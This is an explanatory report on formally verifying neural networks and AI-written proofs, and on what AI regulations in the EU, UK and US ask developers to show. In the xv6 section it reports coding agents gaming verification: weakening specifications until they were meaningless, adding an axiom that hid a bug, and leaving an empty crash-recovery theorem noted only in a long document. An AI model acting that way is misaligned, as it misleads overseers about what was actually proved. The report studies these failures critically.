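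The best-known early results, from 2017, concern ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. Checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Verification tools now compete every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

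### Proving that the car stops

Researchers describe what the camera sees by replacing it with another trained network that generates the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies the idea to braking. The image generator takes the distance and a few numbers that account for other variation, such as lighting. Joined to the perception and control networks, it forms one large network that turns these inputs into a braking command. The verifier then has to consider only the images that the generator can produce.

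The most complete results come from Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They divided the starting conditions, up to 60 metres and 30 metres a second, into 10,000 cells, and treated each cell as follows:

1. They simulated many random starts. If the car hit the obstacle in any of them, they marked the cell as refuted.
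2. Otherwise they calculated limits on the images, then on the distance estimates, then on the braking commands, and so on the car's distance and speed one step later. They repeated this for up to 238 steps, or about 12 seconds.
3. Where the limits grew too loose to settle the matter, they split the cell or worked backwards from the collision to show that the car could not get there.

Working backwards settled more cells than any other method of proof. The table compares the results with the earlier ones.

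| Images and method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

We can learn little about the networks from most of the refuted cells, because with the braking force in this model, a car that brakes fully from the first moment still hits the obstacle from about 32% of the starting conditions. Nearly all the undecided colour cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

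The proofs apply to an image generator that stands in for the camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera. The greyscale result, the only complete one, also relies on the cruder of the two generators. Its images scored 0.45 for similarity to the simulator's, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.82 for the colour generator. A regulator would need evidence that the generator covers night, rain and a dirty lens. The proofs also cover only a stationary obstacle, so they don't apply to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

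A requirement for proof could even make the car worse, because a developer would be tempted to choose a less accurate network that is easier to verify. The colour result uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark did. In about ten GPU-hours, the researchers could prove 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original, although the original's distance errors were less than half as large.

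### Certificates with no time limit

Twelve seconds is long enough for braking, but a medicine pump may run for days. The earlier pump proof covered any number of hours because no single hour could break its 500-milligram limit. For more complicated machines, people often can't find such a limit by hand, so researchers train a network to propose one. The network calculates a number *V* from the machine's current state, and the verifier checks three conditions:

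- *V* is zero or less in every state where the machine may start.
- *V* is above zero in every dangerous state.
- If *V* is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step.

A function that meets all three conditions is called a barrier certificate, and it shows that the machine never reaches a dangerous state. A related tool, the Lyapunov function, can show that a machine settles towards a target, as a drone does when it hovers. Training may produce a bad certificate, but the verifier will reject it.

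The systems are still small. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses certificate networks with ten or fewer neurons per layer. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the computation required by branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of variables needed to describe the machine, and calls very large systems a fundamental challenge. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 problems in a set of safety certificates for machines with two to six variables, and half the certificates were valid.

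### What the 2026 competition measured

The main part of the competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It left about 6% of the questions unsettled. The table gives its results on four sets of questions.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
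| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Generated images of a road | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs that vary seems to matter as much as the network's size. But the rows are not a fair comparison, because the people who set the photograph questions had removed the easy ones. The participants also voted on which sets would count, so 94% is not the success rate a developer should expect on a new product.

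For photographs, the usual property to prove is robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer. Developers trained one set of networks to be easy to verify. The most accurate of these for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, classified 85% correctly. But the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by less than 1%. Another 14% of the checks ran past the 1,000-second limit. When the permitted change was about 3%, the best provable figure was 35%.

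The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool had 94 such results, while the winner had one. Many tools also model the network's arithmetic as exact, although the real network rounds. "Proved" in this competition means less than a machine-checked proof, because a tool can report success without producing a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal. Until tools supply them, a regulator could at least require the same answer from two tools written by different teams.

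Building a verifier has become easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It scored within 3% of the winner and had no recorded wrong answers. One of them had written an earlier verifier and helps to organise the competition, so this doesn't show what a newcomer could do.

### Large language models

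A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Some researchers have proved properties of single layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that safety researchers use to interpret what a layer does. For GPT-2, a model from 2019, they calculated how far such a network can differ from the real layer when someone rewords a sentence. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they estimated the range of inputs reaching each layer from sample rewordings instead of calculating it from the sentence. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the method could certify only 48% of 480 checks in GPT-2's second layer, even when the inputs varied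 by just 0.001. A standard method certified 0.2%.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how likely a complete model is to give an acceptable reply, but only for one prompt at a time. Its tool explores the most likely replies first and checks each finished reply against a rule. Suppose the replies that pass add up to 70% of the probability and those that fail to 12%. The other 18% is undecided, so the chance of an acceptable reply is between 70% and 88%. These limits are certain for that prompt and rule, whereas a tester who samples replies can easily miss the rare ones.

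The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. Each prompt took about two minutes. For toxic language, the tool certified Llama 3.3 70B as risky on 279 of 300 prompts and safe on one. It certified Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, as risky on 54 and safe on 142. "Safe" here means that at least 90% of the probability goes to acceptable replies, so a model certified as safe on a prompt could still give a toxic reply one time in ten. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, or about two dozen words, and longer replies take more computation.

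The rule used to judge replies is a further weakness. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues used Detoxify, which is itself a trained classifier. The proof therefore establishes how often replies pass Detoxify, which may differ from how often people would find them acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes the other guarantees available for models of this size. They apply to filters around the model, samples of prompts, tests, or records of what the model did, and none covers the worst that the network itself could do.

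#### Is the obstacle computation or specification?

Some properties can be stated exactly but take too much computation to prove today. For example, no current tool can prove that a whole large model never prints a particular 20-character password, whatever the prompt. Faster tools might change that, since the ACAS Xu checks went from days to under two minutes in nine years. It is easier for a developer to add a filter after the model that blocks the password, much as the dose limiter blocks a large dose, but the filter would not stop the model from spelling the password backwards.

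"Never gives harmful advice" is different. Unlimited computing power would not help, because nobody can tell the computer exactly what to look for.

In one set of competition problems, researchers tried to express the meaning of a question mathematically. A chatbot should admit to being a machine when a user asks, so it first has to recognise the question. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to convert them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. The task was to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The statement is precise, but the box may leave out a wording that nobody generated. The proof also covers only the classifier, not the language model that supplied the numbers.

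Sometimes the property to be proved is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed 21% of the time. No verifier can prove that such a model is unaffected by synonyms, so the developer would have to change the model before attempting a proof.

### What a regulator could require now

The table applies these results to the pump, the car and a chatbot. In the first three rows, a small network sets the pump's dose from a few sensor readings.

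| Requirement | Formal statement | Could a regulator require proof today? |
|---|---|---|
| The dose never exceeds 50 milligrams | Dose ≤ 50 for every reading in the permitted range | Yes |
| A higher drug reading never leads to a higher dose | If reading *x* ≤ reading *y*, then dose(*x*) ≥ dose(*y*) | Yes |
| A small sensor error changes the dose by at most 2 milligrams | A limit on the change in dose for a given change in reading | Yes |
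| The car stops before a stationary obstacle | *d* > 0 until *v* = 0 | Yes, relative to an approved model of the camera |
| The car recognises every pedestrian | None agreed | No |
| The chatbot never prints a certain password | The password does not appear in any reply | Only for a filter, not for the model |
| The chatbot never gives harmful advice | None agreed | No |

Industry already writes requirements of the kinds in the first three rows. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition's questions about the remaining life of aircraft parts. Each tested whether the estimate stayed stable when sensor readings changed slightly, moved in the right direction as the readings shifted, or stayed within an expected range for given inputs. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving that the property held in 45 and failed in 17. But the questions about stability and direction applied only near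 particular points taken from test data. A regulator would have to specify the whole operating range in its rule, or a developer could choose convenient points.

The rule would also have to cover cases where the verifier runs out of time before settling whether the property is true. The developer will prefer to treat it as true, but a regulator could forbid the network from operating in the undecided region. The braking system could hand over to a simple program there that brakes fully. Nobody can mark out such a region for a general-purpose chatbot, because that would require the missing definition of a harmful reply.

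## Safeguarded AI and proofs written by AI: whether the methods and skills now exist

A model that nobody can verify may still be able to write ordinary software and prove that the software is correct. The British government does not require suppliers to use AI for this, but it funds research into how much can be done this way. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, and has since rewritten much of the plan because AI improved faster than expected.

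### ARIA's programme and how it changed

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, for example in running energy networks or planning clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would check what the AI proposed against a safety specification before anyone acted on it. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, ARIA hoped the demonstrations would also build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

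The work had three strands. One set of teams would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and another would apply them. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page records that the first phase of the competition for this money paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

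In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that the winner was supposed to develop.

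ARIA then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, this plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had proved this wrong. Such projects can take a lot of labour. In the first round, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in the medicines supply chain in order to model it.

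Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published the revised thesis in May 2026. Under it, the programme moves the £18 million to tools and begins with cybersecurity. According to the thesis, "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

The Ministry of Defence wrote its 1991 standard for tools that it expected to mature within a decade, but some took longer. ARIA made the opposite mistake by planning to fund abilities that arrived without its help. Anyone who writes particular methods into an AI law could make either mistake. The judgement about gatekeepers is political and gives little evidence of whether they would work. But if the people running this programme no longer expect early agreement on a rule about gatekeepers, other governments should not count on it either.

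In December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of testers attacks each finished system. This is close to the trial on realistic products that American experts recommended in 1991, which nobody is known to have run for 00-55. But ARIA expects to fund only a few projects, so we may not learn much from the results about ordinary suppliers.

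### What proof cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that proving some 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, of which about nine went into tools and methods that others could reuse. To keep the problem manageable, they limited the kernel to one processor core and made most of its code uninterruptible.

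DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested whether software with such proofs keeps attackers out. In its HACMS programme, engineers put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, where they withstood sustained attack by professional testers. Proofs about seL4 showed that untrusted software on the helicopter could not interfere with the critical parts, so the engineers did not have to verify that software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

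HACMS showed that proof can be worth having, but it did not show that many suppliers could afford it. Ammann points out that the effort of proof has historically grown quickly with the size of the system. The work also needed rare specialists, and an expert could spend days proving a single lemma (an intermediate result) about programs whose parts run at the same time.

### What AI can now prove

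On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with his own computer checks, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

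After this it is hard to argue that safety proofs will be too long or too difficult for AI to write. But the statement to be proved about a piece of software is seldom as short as the Riemann hypothesis, or one on which everybody already agrees. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis states, and it takes only a few lines of Lean to express. People could check those lines and leave the other 17 million to a computer.

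Many tests of AI's ability to verify software use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the easiest kind, DafnyBench, the model receives a program and its specification and has to restore missing hints that the verifier needs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that success rose "from 68% to 96% in just over a year". But the 96% counts a problem as solved if any of the models solved it, and the best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). *AxDafny* (2026) has since reached 92.7%.

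The vericoding benchmark is harder because the model has to write the program as well as the proof. Other researchers gave models theorems from existing projects to prove. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) used 660 theorems from seL4, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) used theorems from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory.

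| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, June 2026 | Program and specification | Hints for the verifier | 92.7% |
| Vericoding benchmark, September 2025 | Specification | Program and proof, typically under 100 lines | 27% in Lean, 82% in Dafny |
| seL4, February 2026 | Theorem | Proof | 51.7% |
| Iris, July 2026 | Lemma | Proof | 100% of 4,257 |

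The rows cover different models and problems, so they don't show a trend. The Iris result is still remarkable, because the doubts of the early 1990s were greatest about this kind of program. Kan and colleagues used an ordinary coding agent with no special training in proof. It had up to 30 attempts at each lemma, and a separate program rejected tricks such as assuming the result. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they tried, most of which were easier.

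People had already proved these lemmas in a public library, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. The researchers also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into Lean, and it proved them all. But in every row of the table, people had written the statement to be proved or the specification the AI worked from.

### An operating system in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe a project much closer to what a supplier would have to do. They used Claude agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line teaching operating system that its programmers had not designed for proof. Xv6 runs on several processor cores and accepts interrupts at almost any moment, which seL4 avoided.

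The researchers proved, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. Unlike the SHOLIS proofs, this proof is about the machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler. It also covers power failures and every order in which the cores might act. In the process they found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, and two in the hardware model and its translation tools.

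The project took 102 days. Even if both researchers had worked every day, that would be less than seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. The subscriptions were flat-rate and the agents processed 174 billion tokens, so a company paying by the token would probably have spent much more. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4 again would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees, by multiplying one agent's average of $12.60 a problem by 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals. Even that might be cheaper than 20 person-years of specialists' time.

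Keeping the proof up to date also took little work. The researchers moved to a new version of xv6 on 26 occasions, and a typical update took an agent 35 minutes and required two human prompts. A law that required new proofs for every update would now be far less burdensome than experience with the C-130J suggests, at least for ordinary code.

#### What the two experts contributed

The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, totalling about 160,000 words. Most were short instructions to finish a particular proof. The long ones settled design questions, because the agents were poor at choosing the concepts for a proof. For the file system, the agents reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory. Several times an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers threw away its work and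 started again with a better description of the problem.

The agents also took shortcuts. Early on, when specifications and proofs were in the same file, they would change a specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until the specification was meaningless. One agent added an axiom that hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Late in the project, the researchers asked whether all the work was finished and learned that the crash-recovery theorem was empty. It assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash, so it did not cover the files a user had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

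Few contractors have staff like these two, who have built verified systems for years. Kaashoek also co-wrote xv6. They had a good defence against weak specifications, because the proofs of all the parts had to combine into one theorem about what appears on the screen. A specification too weak for the other parts therefore usually caused a failure. This defence did not protect them where the final theorem itself was too weak.

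### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof about the dose limiter can succeed and be nearly worthless. Suppose a developer puts the limiter's three-part specification in one file, and an AI writes a separate file containing a program that always returns 0. If the AI never states that the program must meet the specification, the verifier checks little more than that the program cannot crash, and then reports success.

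In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) looked for cases like this. They reran a published method for producing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 to make ten attempts at each of 164 short programming problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, only 1.9% had a proof that referred to the separate specification, and 94.7% contained no formal claim about their result.

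These figures don't mean that 98% of the programs were wrong. The method's example prompt contains no such claim, so the AI roughly followed the example, and a program can make a useful claim without mentioning the separate file. But a regulator told only that 99% of the code was "verified" would badly misjudge what the supplier had proved.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof does not refer to the specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of the programs that passed this check failed hidden tests, which suggests that many of the specifications were incomplete. On the harder set of problems, only 7.8% of all attempts produced a program that passed both the proof check and the tests.

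A correct specification can also leave out something that matters. *AxDafny* verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems, but only six of them passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. Converting the programs from Dafny to Python may have slowed them down, but the proofs did not cover speed.

The xv6 theorem has a gap of this kind. It limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a system that never printed would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this, and ran the system to confirm that it does respond. Their theorem also does not rule out one program obtaining another's secrets.

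#### When the AI chooses what to prove

The programmer Dan Luu's *agentic testing*, from September 2026, examines what happens if nobody tells the AI what to prove. Luu had agents write a program for Zstd, a widely used data compression format. Some agents received only the task, and others also got a short instruction such as "Use Lean 4". Luu ran each version of the prompt 160 times and checked the results with hidden tests.

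Telling agents to use formal methods brought little or no benefit. They mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic and relied on ordinary tests for everything else. One proof assumed that three numbers were within their limits and then concluded the same thing. Agents often got the order of the data wrong and missed the mistake because their test data read the same in both directions. Of the 160 agents told to use Kani, a verification tool for Rust, one found a significant bug with it and corrected the program.

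Luu warns against giving much weight to the exact ranking, and a brief instruction is a poor substitute for an expert. But giving such an instruction may be close to what a supplier with no expertise would do under a law that only said "use formal methods". That supplier could produce plenty of valid proofs that were irrelevant to the dangerous parts of its product.

### Checking what people meant

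Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks the main difficulty now is turning what people want into something a computer can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates". From the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want 1, 3, 4, which leaves out every number that occurs twice. A proof can show that a program does one or the other, but only the user knows which is right.

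Computers can still find some weak specifications. One method takes a correct example, changes the answer, and sees whether the specification rejects the change. For the dose limiter, a request of 80 milligrams should give a dose of 50. Changing the dose to 0 tests two versions of the specification:

- With only the conditions *d* ≤ 50 and *d* ≤ *r*, a dose of 0 passes, so the specification is too weak.
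- With the third condition, *d* = *r* or *d* = 50, it fails, because 0 is neither 80 nor 50.

Lahiri reports that this kind of check caught a mistake experts had missed in a specification for finding the elements two lists have in common. The experts had rated it "strong", but it only required every element of the answer to be in both lists, so an empty answer always satisfied it. But the method depends on correct examples. If everyone involved believes that 50 milligrams is safe for a child, every example will agree with the specification and the check will find nothing.

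Another method, used in the TiCoder system that Lahiri helped develop, is to generate several candidate programs, find an input for which their outputs differ, and have the user choose the right output. This resembles the "animation" that the ministry wanted in 1991, except that the computer picks the cases most likely to expose a misunderstanding. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

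The effect is large, but the study was small and used short, self-contained tasks. Lahiri lists the move from such benchmarks to real systems as an open problem, and asks what a specification would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. ARIA is funding work on similar questions, including how to help people state goals they find hard to put into words, and how to combine the wishes of groups that disagree about acceptable risks.

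### Judging the assumptions

Even a good specification leaves the assumptions behind the proof, and bugs found in verified systems tend to be there. In early 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the language's chief architect, says that this "was not expected to be possible yet". One of the main theorems states that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (On its own, that would also be true of a program that compressed nothing.)

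The blogger kirancodes then used another AI agent to attack the result, running the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. These findings are evidence in favour of the proofs, but they also show that an attacker can target code the proofs don't cover, so a buyer needs to know which parts are covered.

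Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to assume that their mathematical model of the computer was right. They compared it with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, using 77 small tests, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but in the model a disk carried out requests in the order received, which was not always true in the emulator. They had to correct the model and repair the proofs that relied on it.

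This case was favourable because engineers had designed the hardware, an official specification existed, and the researchers could run the same test on the model and the machine. A model of how patients clear a drug would be harder to check, and nobody has a comparable test for a model of how people respond to a chatbot's advice.

AI may eventually help with these judgements, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers put human agreement at about 77%. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* repeated the test with three newer models. Two did about as well as guessing and the third did worse.

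Models might do better at reviewing a specification than at choosing between research proposals, which is a different task. The humans did not agree very closely either. But within weeks of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, leading models were doing no better than chance on a safety question that required judgement. A regulator has no good reason to assume that skill at proof will lead to good judgement about safety.

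### What remains of the skills objection

#### For suppliers

Williams had expected engineers to find proof harder to learn than specification. For ordinary software, AI has largely removed that difficulty. A supplier no longer needs a team of experienced provers like the one that worked on SHOLIS, and the cost of proof alone is a much weaker excuse for not doing it than it was.

Verification with AI still needs people who can decide what to prove. Luu's agents proved little of value with almost no guidance, while the xv6 agents verified an operating system with help from two experts. Most suppliers would fall somewhere between these cases. No study has yet measured how an ordinary contractor would do after, say, a few weeks of training, so claims that any company can now produce useful proofs are guesswork.

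Companies may also be able to buy the service. In November 2026, Dina reported in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that a London start-up had raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. That is a small sum, and the customer would still have to know what the rules should be. None of this helps prove a property of a large trained model if nobody can state that property.

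#### For regulators

Regulators are now better off in one respect, because their staff can check a proof by machine without having to understand it. Checking the whole xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. SHOLIS's customer had no such check for the Z proofs.

Understanding what the theorem means is much more work. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem come to about 4,600 lines, more than two-thirds of the length of the operating system, and they rest on a hardware model of another 21,000 lines. Ammann writes that as proof becomes cheaper, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to examine carefully. If AI lets suppliers submit many more proofs, a regulator will need more people who can examine specifications and assumptions, though it can do without specialists in proof.

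The skills objection therefore applies more strongly today to regulators than to suppliers. The British government is spending more on technical staff and research, but mostly for other purposes. In October 2026 it announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI, and the institute's job is to test models before release.

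A regulator could make the work easier by asking suppliers for more than the proof. The xv6 researchers published a list of what they trusted, described what their theorem left out, and reported where their model had disagreed with real machines. A supplier could add examples of wrong behaviour that its specification rejects. Someone who knows medicine but little logic could then ask, for instance, why none of the examples is an overdose for a child.

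## What AI rules ask developers to show: tests, safety cases or proof

None of the main published rules for the most powerful AI models requires a formal proof of safety. The table groups four current arrangements and one bill by what a developer must show.

| Rule | Kind | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Mostly goal-based | That the model's risks are acceptable, by criteria the developer sets and justifies |
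| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | What it does about catastrophic risk, and that it keeps to its own published plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure, with power to add rules | Nearly the same as in California |
| US federal access before release | Access | Unknown, because the government has not published its criteria |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | A ban, then approval | Whatever a new agency decides |

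### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, harms on a very large scale). One way they can show that they have done so is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

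That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, takes a developer through four steps:

1. List the risks and, for the main ones, define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide, with a safety margin, whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are.
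4. Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and gives the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The result is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Some parts are prescriptive, such as the requirement that the report include at least five random samples from each relevant test. But the estimate of risk can be a single word such as "moderate", whereas SIL 4 sets a numerical limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

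The code also differs from the goal-based 00-56 in who defines "safe". The Ministry of Defence set the test for its suppliers, "as low as reasonably practicable", whereas developers following the code define and apply their own standard of acceptable risk. The AI Office can still object, because following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gave 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

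Bengio also co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, and the code lists a similar idea, "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", sixth among its eight examples of safety measures. A developer may therefore offer a proof, but can use output filters or staged access instead.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have set up a framework meant to prevent catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state then passed a law that mainly requires disclosure. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could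 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but it sets no limit on how high that risk may be.

Two clauses go further than disclosure. The developer must comply with its own framework, a requirement that, like a warranty, favours developers that promise little. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. This second clause would be well suited to claims like those in the VIPER brochures.

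New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail" and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

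New York could still become more prescriptive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial services department has broad power to make rules under the Act, and the governor has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". But the office that oversees the Act got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and an office that small would struggle to judge a difficult safety argument. The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

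Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The history of 00-55 supports that worry. But the ministry replaced its prescriptive rule with a duty to argue that the product was safe enough, and the state laws contain no such duty.

The federal arrangement is the hardest to classify. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's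 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A developer can't prepare evidence for criteria it hasn't seen. Suppliers in 1989 were able to read a draft of Britain's mandate, and their complaints changed it.

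### What a ban would accept as evidence

The strongest American proposal is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had "clear rules and model review processes". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment and that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

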